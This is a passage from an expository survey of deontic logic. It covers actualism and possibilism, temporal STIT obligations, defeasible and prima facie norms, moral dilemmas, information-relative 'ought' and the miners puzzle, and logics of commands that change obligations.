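The dispute resembles the one about detachment in Chisholm's story. Both sides can accept that Procrastinate ought to decline given that she won't write the review. Actualists detach a duty to decline because it is *true* that she won't write it. The temporal reply to Chisholm allowed this step only once the failure was *settled*, and her failure is not settled. The encyclopedia lists Thomason, who thought the reluctant flyer shouldn't cancel the meeting, as a possibilist.

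On an intermediate position, what Procrastinate ought to do depends on what she can make sure of now. In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman describe a course of action as securable if the agent could form an intention now that would lead her to carry it out. If Procrastinate would write the review as long as she made a firm plan today, her laziness is no excuse and she ought to accept. If no plan she could make today would get the review written, she ought to decline. This seems the most sensible basis for advice, though someone whose future conduct really is beyond her present control still escapes the duty.

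### Single choices and whole strategies

Horty's chapter *Strategic Oughts* (2001) extends dominance from single actions to strategies and uses it to analyse this debate. A strategy is a function that assigns to each moment one of the actions available then. The values in Procrastinate's table show that the verdict depends heavily on whether we compare single actions or strategies.

- **Her first choice.** Accepting leaves open outcomes worth 10 and 0, while declining is worth 5. Neither dominates, so she has no duty to accept and none to decline.
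- **Her strategies.** "Accept, then write" is worth 10, "accept, then don't write" is worth 0, and declining is worth 5. The strategy of accepting and writing dominates the others, so she ought to accept.
- **Her first choice, with her failure to write taken as settled.** Accepting is now worth 0, so declining dominates and she ought to decline.

The strategic ought therefore supports the possibilists' conclusion. The ought for a single choice yields the actualists' conclusion only if we delete a history that Procrastinate could still bring about, and the tree alone never justifies that deletion. Once she has accepted, her only remaining choice is between outcomes worth 10 and 0, and everyone agrees that she ought to write the review.

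### Lasting duties and the power to change them

*A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) adds obligations and the operators X ("next") and U ("until") to STIT. Each history is a sequence of numbered stages. At every stage, the model labels at least one of each agent's available actions as allowed, instead of ranking histories. Oₐp is true if p holds whenever agent a takes an allowed action, whatever the other agents do.

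Their example of a lasting duty is a loan with no fixed repayment date, on which the borrower must pay interest every year until she repays the principal. In the "until" notation above, this is (Oₐ[a]interest) U repaid. This formula is too strong, because "until" requires that she eventually repay. It is false on a history where she never does, although her duty to pay interest continues forever. Adding "or Oₐ[a]interest always holds" fixes this.

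Promises with no date are harder to formalize. Rong and Ding write them as FOₐ[a]p, which puts the obligation at some later stage and leaves the promiser with no obligation until then. The obvious alternative, OₐFp, demands too much of a single choice when the duty takes several, because every action allowed now would have to guarantee that she eventually keeps the promise. Accepting today can't guarantee that Procrastinate will write tomorrow.

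The logic also describes powers to change duties, a subject that Rong and Ding take from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. Suppose Ben has offered to sell Ana his phone. By accepting, she would create a duty for herself to pay and a duty for Ben to hand over the phone. Her power is:

◇[Ana]X(O_Ana[Ana]pay ∧ O_Ben[Ben]hand-over)

In words, Ana can now see to it that both duties hold at the next stage. The ◇ is there because she has the power even if she turns the offer down. The X is there because no one's actions at a given stage can change anyone's obligations at that stage, so her acceptance can change only later obligations. Other logicians represent the use of a power as an update to the model.

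Rong and Ding admit two limits of this formula. First, the choice of a single X is somewhat arbitrary, since ◇[a]XXp, which takes effect after two stages, may describe a power equally well. Second, ◇ expresses what an agent is physically able to do, which Hohfeld distinguished from legal power. A woman locked in a cellar without a pen keeps her legal power to sell her house, but under the formula she loses it. The formula also counts the ability to bring about a duty to pay for a window by smashing it as a legal power, which few people would.

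To model legal power more closely, they suggest □G([a]p → Xq), which means that whenever a sees to it that p, q holds at the next stage. If p is "Ana accepts" and q is the pair of duties, this attaches the legal effect to the act without requiring that she be able to perform it. But if she can never perform it, the formula is true for every q, so her acceptance would have every possible legal effect.

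The main technical result is a sound and complete set of axioms and rules, meaning that it proves exactly the formulas that are true in all of these models. According to van Berkel, Yuko Murakami had already proved a corresponding result for Horty's dominance ought in 2005, and Emiliano Lorini had given the first complete axioms for STIT with time in 2013. Rong and Ding also prove that their logic is decidable, so a program can in principle determine whether any formula is valid. Their method may have to search models with about 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, where n grows with the length of the formula. For n = 10, that number has 309 digits. They call this bound very rough and expect that it can be improved, but even the improvement they have in mind would allow running times that grow doubly exponentially.

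A more important gap for changing obligations is that nothing connects the actions allowed at one stage with those allowed at the next. A modeller can state that the borrower's duty lasts until she repays, but nothing in the logic explains why it lasts. Rong and Ding think a logic for several agents needs tokens that represent rights, which agents keep by default and can transfer to one another. DeoTEL's repeaters already persist by default, but agents can't transfer them.

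## When one obligation overrides another

Suppose Mara meets the injured cyclist at twenty past five, with fifteen minutes still to ride. She ought to stop and call an ambulance, even if waiting for it makes her late. But the promise still seems to matter, because it would be odd for her to go home instead of riding on once the ambulance had left.

The philosopher W. D. Ross described such cases in *The Right and the Good* (1930). A prima facie obligation comes from some feature of the situation, such as a promise or an injury, and a person ought to meet it unless it conflicts with a stronger one. What she ought to do all things considered depends on how her prima facie obligations compare. Mara has prima facie obligations to deliver the medicine and to help the cyclist, and all things considered, she ought to help the cyclist.

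### What becomes of the promise

The promise could end up in any of three states, and Mara ought to do something different in each.

- **Cancelled.** While she waits, her neighbour rings and releases her. When the ambulance comes, she can go home, and she owes him nothing.
- **Suspended.** The ambulance comes at half past five. She can still arrive by a quarter to six, so the promise revives and she ought to ride on.
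- **Broken with justification.** The ambulance comes at ten to six and she arrives at five past. She was right to stop, but her neighbour had no medicine at six, and she owes him an explanation. This is a residual obligation, meaning one that an unmet obligation leaves behind.

A logic can identify the right obligation and still confuse these outcomes. In *How Knowledge Triggers Obligation* (Grossi, Kooi and colleagues, 2021), Driss has promised to be at a party on time and sees a car accident on the way. The paper ranks situations with no accident and a kept promise highest, followed by other situations with no accident, then accidents in which Driss helps, and finally everything else. Before the accident, the best situations open to him are those in which he keeps his promise. Afterwards, they are those in which he helps, so his obligation changes as it should.

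However, once an accident has happened, the ranking places helping and arriving on time no higher than helping and arriving late. Even if Driss could do both, he would have no obligation to be on time, so the accident has in effect cancelled his promise. The solution is to rank situations in which he keeps his promise and also helps if there is an accident above those in which he helps if there is an accident but breaks his promise. He then ought to do both whenever he can.

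Grossi and colleagues also define Ross's two notions. Someone has a prima facie obligation to do p if she would be obliged to do p after learning some fact. She has an all-things-considered obligation if she would be obliged to do p after learning everything that has happened. For example, a president who doesn't know that her country has been invaded by land has a prima facie obligation to send the army. The definition of prima facie obligation covers duties that people would have if they knew more, but it doesn't fit Ross's example. Driss already knows about the accident, and learning more wouldn't bring back his duty to be on time. Under this definition, he therefore no longer has even a prima facie obligation to keep his promise, whereas Ross holds that he still does.

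### Exceptions and ranks

Deontic logicians usually represent norms that can be overridden as defeasible rules, which hold by default. When two such rules conflict, a priority between them determines which one applies. The priority can come from specificity, so that an exception overrides the general rule, or from an assigned rank.

John Horty's standard example of specificity uses three rules of table manners: you ought not to eat with your fingers, you ought to put your napkin on your lap, and if you are served asparagus, you ought to eat it with your fingers. The asparagus rule should defeat the rule about fingers but not the one about napkins. A guest served asparagus would have contradictory duties if every general rule carried over to special cases, and no duty to use a napkin if none did.

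According to Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, one norm overrides another if it meets three conditions:

- Nobody can do what both norms require.
- The overriding norm has the more specific condition.
- Someone could satisfy that condition and still comply with the other norm.

The last condition separates exceptions from contrary-to-duty norms. "If you murder someone, do it gently" has a more specific condition than "don't murder", but it doesn't override the ban, because nobody can satisfy its condition while obeying the ban.

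Exceptions cause problems for logics that use a single ranking of worlds, such as Hansson's. If you ought not to eat with your fingers, nobody does so in the best worlds. If you ought to eat asparagus with your fingers, people do so in the best of the asparagus worlds. So the best worlds contain no asparagus, which implies that you ought not to be served any. Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception. James Delgrande's approach avoids it by making a world where you eat asparagus with your fingers as good as one where you eat something else with a fork. But then people eat with their fingers in some of the best worlds, so the general ban no longer holds.

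Parent keeps Delgrande's ranking of worlds by how good they are and adds a second ranking by how normal they are. To evaluate "you ought not to eat with your fingers", the logic compares the most normal worlds in which you eat with your fingers with the most normal worlds in which you don't. Asparagus isn't served in any of these worlds, so the ban still holds. However, the modeller has to specify that asparagus is unusual, and do the same for every other exception.

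Specificity doesn't settle Mara's case, because neither "she has promised" nor "someone is injured" is more specific than the other. One could write a special norm for people who meet an injured person on the way to keeping a promise, but every other pair of duties that might clash would need one too. Specificity can also favour the wrong norm. Suppose Mara works for a courier firm that tells its riders not to stop for injured people during a delivery. This rule is more specific than the general duty to help the injured, but it shouldn't override that duty. A logic therefore also needs to rank norms by importance or authority.

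### Exception or violation?

If someone hasn't done what a norm normally requires, they may have broken it or they may fall under an exception. Van der Torre and Tan (1999), in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, call this the diagnostic problem. They illustrate it with a version of the cottage rules:

1. There should not be a fence around the cottage.
2. If the cottage is next to a cliff, there should be a white fence.
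3. If there is a fence, it should be white.
4. There is a white fence.

Whether the owner's white fence breaks the first rule depends on whether there is a cliff. If there is, the second rule cancels the first and the owner has done nothing wrong. If there isn't, the owner has broken the first rule and is now following the third. In that case the ban is still in force, and the violation only "overshadows" it, a term from the earlier paper *Cancelling and overshadowing* (van der Torre and Tan, 1995).

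They diagnose a violation unless a more specific obligation overrides the norm. Their motivation comes from legal reasoning, where criminals should have as few opportunities as possible to excuse themselves by claiming that their behaviour was exceptional.

The formal version also uses rankings of goodness and normality. The owner is in violation if, for each of the most normal situations still possible, there is a better situation that is no longer possible, is at least as normal, and matches it in everything outside the owner's control. The owner controls the fence but not the cliff. If the cottage has a fence and there is no cliff, the same cottage without the fence would be better, so the owner is in violation. If the cottage has a fence and is on a cliff, the same clifftop cottage without the fence would be worse, so the owner is not in violation.

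This works well for an inspector who sees the fence through fog and can't tell whether there is a cliff. Cottages normally aren't near cliffs, so the inspector presumes a violation until someone finds one. That seems fair, since the owner can easily point out a cliff if it exists. The opposite presumption would let anybody build a fence and appeal to unspecified circumstances.

This logic handles Mara's case badly if she arrives at five past six. No more specific norm overrides her promise, so she gets the same diagnosis as if she had stopped for coffee. If we add a special norm about meeting injured people, it cancels her duty to deliver and leaves her with nothing to explain. Van der Torre and Tan recognise that their logic doesn't cover such obligations. They say a cliff cancels the ban on fences completely, whereas a promise broken to prevent a disaster still holds as a prima facie obligation.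 They have a separate system in which stronger prima facie obligations override weaker ones, but they leave open how to combine it with exceptions based on specificity.

It also matters whether Mara complies with the overriding norm. Parent explains that someone doesn't violate a general norm if they comply with a more specific one that overrides it. But the formal definition excuses anyone to whom the more specific norm *applies*, whether or not they comply. This makes no difference in the asparagus example, where the only way to break the specific norm is to not eat with your fingers. It does make a difference if we have added the special norm about helping and Mara ignores the cyclist and goes to the cinema. The definition then counts only her failure to help as a violation and excuses the broken promise. Parent's informal explanation gives the better result, because the cyclist's need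 for help doesn't excuse Mara from her promise if she didn't help him.

### A temporary exception

Soldà and colleagues show how to write an exception that ends. They let the quarantine norm give way to any explicit permission to leave, such as the one that lasts until an emergency is resolved. In the notation for repeaters, the two norms are:

- positive → Maintainᵈ(quarantine, negative)
- emergency → Rep(P∼quarantine, {resolved})

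The superscript d stands for "defeasible". Instead of repeating "quarantine is obligatory", the first norm repeats "if nothing permits leaving quarantine, quarantine is obligatory".

Suppose Leo tests positive on Monday, a fire breaks out in his building on Tuesday, and the fire brigade puts it out on Wednesday. On Monday he must stay in. On Tuesday and Wednesday the permission is in force, so he has no obligation to quarantine and incurs no fine for leaving. On Thursday the permission has ended, but the quarantine repeater has been running all week, so he must stay in again without anything having to restart the obligation. If the government had cancelled the obligation instead, the repeater would have stopped and he would have had no obligation on Thursday.

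So DeoTEL can distinguish suspension from cancellation, but justified breaches are harder to handle. We can treat Mara's promise as suspended by permitting her not to deliver from the time of the accident until the ambulance comes.

| Ambulance comes | What DeoTEL yields at six | Is this right? |
|---|---|---|
| 5:30 | delivery is due as usual | yes |
| 5:50 | delivery is due, and she breaks the obligation | no, since she couldn't have arrived in time |
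| 6:10 | nothing is due, and the promise's repeater stops | only in part, since she still owes an explanation |

In the second row, the exception ends too early. It should last until her ride ends, or the deadline should move.

In the third row, Mara has broken no obligation, so a norm that requires people to call when they break a promise doesn't apply to her. We can fix this by making the obligation to call depend on whether her neighbour has his medicine. If he doesn't have it at six o'clock, she ought to call him, whether she helped a cyclist or dawdled. This seems a sensible way to write residual obligations in general, since people who have been let down usually deserve an explanation even when nobody is at fault. A norm about penalties can still depend on a violation, as the norm about quarantine fines does.

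### Conflicts that no priority settles

Sometimes two obligations conflict and neither has priority. In *An Adaptive Logic Framework for Conditional Obligations and Deontic Dilemmas*, Straßer (2010) discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who felt obliged both to join the fight against Nazi Germany and to stay home with his ill mother. In a simpler case, Anne and Bob are drowning and a rescuer has time to save only one.

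Axiom D makes such conflicts contradictory, but removing D isn't enough to accommodate them. Suppose Op and O¬p are both true. Standard deontic logic combines them into O(p ∧ ¬p). Everything follows from a contradiction, so by inheritance everything becomes obligatory. To avoid this, a logic has to restrict either inheritance or the step that combines obligations.

Parent's logic restricts when two obligations can be combined into one. The rescuer ought to save Anne and ought to save Bob, but it doesn't follow that she ought to save both. Lou Goble instead restricts inheritance, so that an obligation makes its consequences obligatory only if it is free of conflict. But users of Goble's systems may have to add statements about which obligations are free of conflict, and with complicated premises it isn't obvious which statements are safe to add.

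The adaptive logics that Straßer describes do this automatically, by assuming that an obligation is free of conflict until the premises show otherwise. With Anne and Bob, the premises show that at least one of the two obligations is in conflict, but not which. If only one is, the other still implies a duty to save Anne or Bob, so in either case the rescuer ought to save at least one of them. A more cautious version of the logic sets aside every obligation that might be in conflict, so it doesn't yield this conclusion.

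### Axiom D, its weaker form and moral dilemmas

DeoTEL's weakened version of D allows Op and O∼p to hold together only if the facts determine whether p is true. In Leo's conflict over reporting his quarantine, the rules have no model if nothing settles whether he reports. If that is settled either way, both obligations can hold, and he has violated one of them. Soldà and colleagues use this to represent the gentle murder, where a duty to kill and a duty not to kill coexist only because the murderer has killed.

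This is useful for someone who has to list violations after the event, even when the rules were contradictory, but it looks less useful to Leo while he is deciding what to do. However, a modeller can add the rule "Leo reports or he doesn't", which gives two models with one violation in each, so Leo can at least see that he will break an obligation whatever he does. The weakened axiom is therefore quite permissive, since one harmless-looking rule is enough to admit the conflict in advance. The axiom also covers only clashes over a single act. Delivering and helping are different acts, so it doesn't apply to Mara's situation, even when she can't do both.

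The case for going further and letting a logic admit conflicts freely depends partly on whether there are genuine moral dilemmas, in which someone ought, all things considered, to do each of two things but can't do both. One argument for dilemmas is that Anne and Bob have equal claims to rescue, so there is no reason to deny either claim. A rescuer who saves Anne also seems to owe Bob's family at least an expression of regret, which a bystander who could have saved nobody doesn't owe. Obligations also come from different moral systems and institutions, as Straßer points out, and these may not agree. A single person can create a conflict too, for instance by promising to be in two towns at six.

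The main argument against dilemmas has two steps. If the rescuer ought to save Anne and ought to save Bob, then she ought to save both. But "ought" implies "can", and she can't save both. Defenders of dilemmas have to reject one of these steps, and Parent's logic shows that rejecting the first is at least consistent.

Opponents also have a good reply to the point about regret. Mara owes her neighbour an explanation even though nobody thinks she should have left the cyclist, so residual obligations arise even in conflicts that have a clear answer. They show that a prima facie obligation has gone unmet, but not that the person ought to have met it all things considered. On this view, the rescuer ought, all things considered, to save one of the two, and she may choose which.

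That reply supports D only for conclusions about what to do all things considered. Prima facie obligations and written rules often conflict, whether or not true dilemmas exist, and under D a single drafting mistake would make a whole legal code contradictory. This strictness is helpful while people are still writing the rules, and van der Torre and Tan mention coherence checks as a way to find out whether draft regulations need changing. Once the rules are in force, it makes more sense to let the list of obligations contain conflicts and apply D only to the verdict drawn from it. DeoTEL uses the same O for the listed obligations and the verdict, so it can't apply D to the verdict alone.

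## How new information changes what one ought to do

Uma is a doctor whose neighbour Sam is ill. She doesn't know this until Sam's daughter Ann tells her. Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation* (2006), hold that Uma becomes obliged to treat Sam only when Ann tells her. But one could also say that Uma already had this duty and Ann only made her aware of it. The recall of Mara's medicine raised the same question.

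The two descriptions rely on different senses of "ought", which Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, distinguish roughly as follows:

- In the *objective* sense, people ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, known and unknown.
- In the *information-relative* sense, they ought to do whatever is best in light of what they know at the time.

Ann's news reveals an objective obligation and creates an information-relative one.

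The best argument for the objective sense comes from advice. Suppose Uma is about to give a patient the usual drug, and a nurse who knows the patient is allergic to it says, "No, you ought to give the other one." The nurse is disagreeing with Uma. But if "ought" meant "best given what Uma knows", Uma would be right and the nurse wrong. One reply is that the nurse makes her advice true by giving it, because Uma then knows about the allergy. Kolodny and MacFarlane answer that Uma and the nurse would then be making compatible claims about different states of knowledge, so the "No" would be out of place. The reply also fails if Uma distrusts the nurse and so learns nothing from her.

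The best argument for the information-relative sense is that people deliberating about what to do can't act on facts they don't have. G. E. Moore, defending the objective sense, replied that we can be justified in saying we ought to do something if it is *probably* best. But when a driver reaches a blind junction on an empty country road, speeding straight through would probably turn out best, and she still ought to slow down. She might not need to if she risked hitting a puddle instead of another car. So what she ought to do depends on how bad the possible outcomes are as well as on which act is most likely to be best.

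### Ten miners and two shafts

A flood threatens ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. We don't know which, and we have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all ten, and blocking the other drowns them all. If we block neither, the water divides between the shafts and drowns one miner. Kolodny and MacFarlane take the case from Derek Parfit, who credits Donald Regan.

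| | Saved if they are in A | Saved if they are in B | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

We ought to block neither. Moore's reply can't explain this, because we know for certain that blocking neither isn't the best act given all the facts. Spencer (2021) writes in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* that the agent subjectively ought to do what they know is objectively wrong.

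Let *p* be the probability that the miners are in A. Blocking A then saves 10*p* miners on average, and blocking B saves 10(1 − *p*). Blocking neither saves 9, so blocking A is better than blocking neither when *p* is above 0.9, and blocking B is better when *p* is below 0.1.

Suppose a report arrives that the miners are in A. If the report is certain, *p* becomes 1 and we ought to block A. If such reports are right only 80% of the time, *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8. We should then be more confident that the miners are in A, but blocking A would save only eight on average, so we still ought to block neither. If a second, independent report of the same quality also puts them in A, *p* rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, and we ought to block A.

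The case also creates a puzzle for logic. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A, and if they are in B, we ought to block B. They are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that we ought to block A or we ought to block B, which contradicts the verdict that we ought to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that modus ponens, the step from "if p, then q" and p to q, isn't generally valid for conditionals like these. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) gives a different account of how "ought" depends on information, in which modus ponens also fails. Willer's semantics, in which new premises can remove old conclusions, suggests another solution.

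Kolodny and MacFarlane show that it isn't enough to distinguish two senses of "ought", with the objective one in the conditionals and the information-relative one in the verdict. Suppose an adviser doesn't know where the miners are but understands the water better than we do. She can see that if we block neither shaft, a wall will collapse and send all the water into B, whereas if we block A, only one miner will drown wherever they are. She says, "No, you ought to block A." Blocking A isn't the best act in light of all the facts, because one of the other two options would save everyone, and it isn't the best in light of our information either.

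A natural response is to make "ought" relative to any body of information, with the objective sense as the special case in which the information is complete. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that if each speaker's "ought" depends on that speaker's own information, we and the adviser are talking past each other, like people in Miami and Anchorage arguing about whether it is warm "here". This is a serious problem for a theory of English, but it matters less for a formal logic, which can label each obligation with the person whose information it depends on.

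### What an announcement changes

Grossi and colleagues use such labels. Their conditional obligations work like Hansson's, except that they depend only on the worlds a person can't rule out. Uma's situation has four possible worlds, which differ in whether Sam is ill and whether she treats him. The two in which he is well are the best, the one in which she treats his illness comes next, and the one in which she leaves it untreated is the worst.

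Before Uma hears the news, she can't rule out any of the four worlds. She treats Sam in only one of the two best worlds, so she has no unconditional obligation to treat him. In this version of the story, Ann shouts in the street that Sam, her father, is ill. The announcement removes the worlds in which he is well, and Uma treats him in the better of the two that remain. She is now obligated to treat him, although the ranking of the worlds hasn't changed.

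Grossi and colleagues use the term epistemic detachment for the inference that if Uma ought to do q given p, and she *knows* that p, then she ought to do q. If the condition only had to be true, or only had to be settled, we would be obliged to block the shaft the miners are in. Epistemic detachment doesn't oblige us to do so, because we don't know where they are.

This logic still gives the wrong answer about the miners. The best worlds we can't rule out are those in which all ten survive, and in each of these we block a shaft. The logic therefore implies that we ought to block A or B, and so ought *not* to leave both open. The problem doesn't arise in the paper's own example of a coin under a cup, where two people ought to bet correctly but neither ought to bet on heads or on tails, because it has no safe third option.

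Pacuit and colleagues avoid this mistake, but their account also fails to imply that we ought to leave both shafts open. They give each history a value and call an action *good* if every best continuation of events includes it. A person is obliged to perform an action if she knows that it is good. This fits Uma's case, because treating Sam was already good before Ann came, and Uma becomes obliged to do it when she learns that it is good. But whichever shaft the miners are in, it would be better to block that one, so leaving both open is not good. Since we don't know which shaft it would be good to block, we have no obligation. The STIT logic in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019) has an operator for each sense of "ought", but its subjective one compares actions by dominance. Each action does worse than another in at least one of the two cases, so none dominates, and we again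 have no obligation to leave both shafts open.

These logics use only the order of the outcomes, but the miners case also depends on how much better one outcome is than another. If blocking neither shaft saved four miners instead of nine, the order would be the same, but blocking either shaft would save more miners on average.

### Obligations that survive further news

Uma's duty to give the usual drug disappears when the nurse tells her about the allergy. Pacuit and colleagues call this duty a *default* obligation because it rests on justified belief instead of knowledge. To define it, they rank histories by plausibility and require the action to be good in all the most plausible ones that fit what she has seen. An *absolute* obligation, by contrast, rests on knowledge, and they say no amount of information can remove it. This seems right for news about what has already happened, but not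 for new events. If someone else collapses in front of Uma on her way to Sam, the best continuation may no longer be the one in which she treats him.

Grossi and colleagues define a similar idea, a *safe* obligation. An obligation to bring about p is safe if:

- p is true in the actual world; and
- among the worlds the person can't rule out, any world at least as good as one where p holds is also one where p holds.

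True information never removes the actual world, so at least one world where p holds remains. The best remaining worlds are at least as good as that one, so p holds in them too.

Oddly, the first condition means that an obligation someone isn't going to meet is never safe. After Ann's announcement, Uma's duty to treat Sam is safe if and only if she will treat him. In the paper's own example, a president has a duty to protect her civilians, but she couldn't break it because she protects them in every world of the model.

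The condition is necessary because "Uma won't treat Sam" would otherwise count as news and would remove every world in which she treats him. Counting only news about what has already happened, which the paper elsewhere separates from what is still to come, would be better. An obligation that p would then be safe if p held in the best remaining worlds whatever true news of that kind arrived. Uma's duty to treat Sam would be safe whether or not she meets it.

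### Obligations from expected value

*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale 2026) presents a logic that gives the right answer about the miners. In Deontic Action Model Logic, every world has a number for how desirable it is. For each action available to an agent, the logic keeps the worlds that could result and averages the values of those she can't tell apart. An action is obligatory if no alternative has a higher average. The obligation operator is also conditional, and its condition must be true after the action. In the miners case, the averages are 5 for blocking A, 5 for blocking B and 9 for blocking neither, so we ought to block neither. If we first remove the worlds in which the miners are in B, the averages become 10, 0 and 9, and we ought to block A.

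The logic assumes that all agents share the same values and that the worlds an agent can't tell apart are equally likely. Cignarale leaves explicit probabilities to future work. Without them, the result depends on how finely the modeller divides the possibilities. Suppose a modeller distinguishes ten cases in which the miners are in A, according to which miner is standing lowest, but only one in which they are in B. Blocking A then has an average value of 100/11, or about 9.1, so it becomes obligatory even though nobody has learned anything.

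The second example is about a duty to inform. A patient needs one of two drugs. The first almost always works but is useless if the patient has a certain allergy. The second works 40% of the time either way. Alice, who will give the drug, doesn't know about the allergy, but her colleague Bethany does.

| | Alice's average for the first drug | Alice's average for the second drug |
|---|---|---|
| Before Bethany tells her | 50 | 40 |
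| After Bethany tells her | 0 | 40 |

Alice ought to give the first drug before she hears about the allergy and the second drug afterwards. Cignarale derives that Bethany ought to tell her about the allergy if Alice ought to give the second drug once she knows.

Without that condition, keeping quiet would be just as obligatory as telling Alice, because the two have the same value for Bethany by the paper's definitions. In both cases she averages over the two drugs that Alice might give, worth 0 and 40, and gets 20. The calculation should take into account what Alice will do with the information. If Alice does what she ought, telling her is worth 40 and keeping quiet is worth 0.

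Cignarale claims to give a sound and complete proof system, but one axiom can't be right as printed. If an action is possible but not obligatory given φ, the axiom makes it obligatory given ¬φ. In the miners case, blocking A isn't obligatory under any condition before we learn where the miners are, so the axiom would wrongly make it obligatory. Adding the requirement that the action have the highest average would repair the axiom.

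### Norms that depend on beliefs

Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, put the agent's beliefs into the norms themselves. ("Doxastic" means "about belief".) For example, a self-driving car could follow either of two norms about cyclists:

- If you believe there is a cyclist on your right, don't move right.
- If you can't rule out a cyclist on your right, don't move right.

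Only the second norm applies to a car that is unsure.

Each norm has a weight, and the agent chooses the action whose violations have the lowest total weight. Suppose an emergency vehicle is coming up behind the car. Failing to move right for it has a weight of 1, and moving right when there is a cyclist has a weight of 2.

| | Cyclist | No cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
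| Don't move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The objectively best action depends on whether there is a cyclist. If the car can't tell, the subjectively best action is the one with the less serious worst case, so it shouldn't move right. Once the car correctly rules out a cyclist, it should move right.

Choosing the action with the least bad worst case also gives the right answer about the miners at even odds, which is to block neither shaft, since that loses at most one of them. But the answer is the same even if we are 99% sure that they are in A, because blocking A could still drown all ten. If we maximize expected value, we should block A once the probability that they are there passes 90%, but under the worst-case rule we should not block it until we have ruled out B completely.

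Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the subjectively and objectively best decisions coincide under two main conditions. First, the norms must be *local*, which chiefly means that the agent's own beliefs determine whether they apply. Second, the agent's beliefs about facts it doesn't control must be true, but they may be incomplete.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because rewriting the norms changes what counts as objectively best. In the paper's local version, the car must move right only if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist. There is no cyclist, but the car isn't sure, so it stays where it is and blocks the emergency vehicle. Staying breaks no norm and counts as objectively best, although under the original norms the objectively best decision was to move right. The two perspectives now agree because the rewritten norms no longer require the action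 that would be best given the facts alone.

The other main result is that, with local norms, a program can quickly translate the decision into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard problem in which a solver must satisfy some constraints and minimize the total weight of the others it breaks. Solving the resulting problem can still take a long time, and Engesser and Ciabattoni had not yet implemented the translation. The logic assumes that agents have consistent beliefs and know what they believe, and that the designer supplies the norms and their weights. It has no update operator, so whenever the car sees something new, someone or something outside the logic has to restate the problem.

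### Duties to find out

If people have no duty to deal with problems they don't know about, they can avoid duties by staying ignorant, as Uma could if she stopped answering the door. Pacuit and colleagues accept ignorance as an excuse for a neighbour but not for a hospital, which ought to know at all times whether a patient is having a heart attack. They say this duty is outside the scope of their logic, and that the hospital has to set up procedures to ensure its staff know whom to treat. Their logic handles duties to inform better. For example, Ann ought to tell Uma about Sam because Ann knows that telling her is good.

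*monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020) rejects defining what one objectively ought to do as what one would do with full information, because giving someone full information can itself change what is best in their situation. The definition also seems to imply that one never ought to learn anything, since a fully informed person has nothing left to learn.

Expected value better explains when we ought to seek information. If we can find out where the miners are before the flood arrives, we save ten instead of nine. We ought to look unless we expect looking to do more harm than the loss of one life. The same reasoning explains why Uma needn't visit all her neighbours every morning, while a hospital ought to monitor patients who could have a heart attack at any moment.

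But the calculation has to include what we will do with what we learn. Suppose we add "look" to the three actions in Cignarale's logic, and that looking would show us the miners are in A. We still wouldn't have decided what to block, so the worlds left after looking are worth 10, 0 and 9. Their average is about 6.3, which makes looking worse than leaving both shafts open straight away. If we instead compare strategies, "look, then block the shaft they are in" is worth 10. As with Professor Procrastinate, the answer depends on whether we compare single actions or strategies.

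Duties to know things are also hard to express in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation* describes a paradox that Lennart Åqvist published in 1967. A guard ought to know that his bank is being robbed. He can know this only if it is true, so by inheritance, the principle that whatever follows from an obligation is also obligatory, it ought to be that the bank is being robbed. One solution is to say that he ought to know *whether* there is a robbery. This implies only that it ought to be that there either is or isn't a robbery, which is harmless. Another is to require an action, such as checking the cameras. Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic can express only the second solution, because it doesn't allow obligations to believe something.

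Sometimes people need to find out what others are going to do. Pacuit and colleagues imagine a man who sees a boy drowning. He has a default obligation to help if he is alone on the beach, but not if he is one of fifty people there, because in some of the best histories a stronger swimmer goes in instead. The same is true of everyone else, so nobody is obliged to help. This may explain why crowds sometimes fail to act, but each person still ought at least to find out whether anyone is going in, and to help settle who will.

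## Promises, commands and changes of rules

An announcement changes obligations by ruling out worlds. Commands, promises, new laws and the neighbour's release of Mara need an update that keeps all the worlds but changes which are acceptable or how they rank.

### Cutting links

*Acts of Commanding and Changing Obligations* (Yamada 2007) presents the simplest logic of this kind. In its example, you are reading in a shared office, and the temperature has risen above 30 degrees. You could open the window, turn on the air conditioner or ignore the heat. Your boss then commands you to open the window. You can still do any of the three, but two of them now violate an obligation.

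In the model, links lead from each world to the worlds that are compatible with a person's obligations there. Oₐp is true at a world if p is true in every world that person a's links lead to from there. The expression !ₐp stands for a command to a to see to it that p, and [!ₐp]q means that q holds after this command. The command deletes all of a's links to worlds where p is false. It doesn't change the facts, what is possible or anyone else's links.

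Before your boss speaks, your links lead to three worlds, one for each option, so you have no obligation to open the window or to leave it shut. The command to open it deletes the links to the worlds where you turn on the air conditioner or ignore the heat. Only the world where you open the window remains, so you ought to open it. You can refuse, but that doesn't restore the links. As Yamada points out, if refusing a command made it void, refusal wouldn't be disobedience.

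Commanding an agent a to see to it that p makes p obligatory for a, written [!ₐp]Oₐp, whenever p doesn't mention a's obligations or permissions. The principle can fail when p does mention them. Suppose there are three worlds, with one link from world 1 to world 2 and one from world 2 to world 3, and q is true only at world 3. Someone then commands a to see to it that a is *permitted* to bring about q.

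- At world 2, q is permitted, because a link leads to world 3. The command keeps the link from 1 to 2.
- At world 3, q isn't permitted, because no links leave it. The command deletes the link from 2 to 3.
- Now no links leave world 2 either, so q is no longer permitted there.
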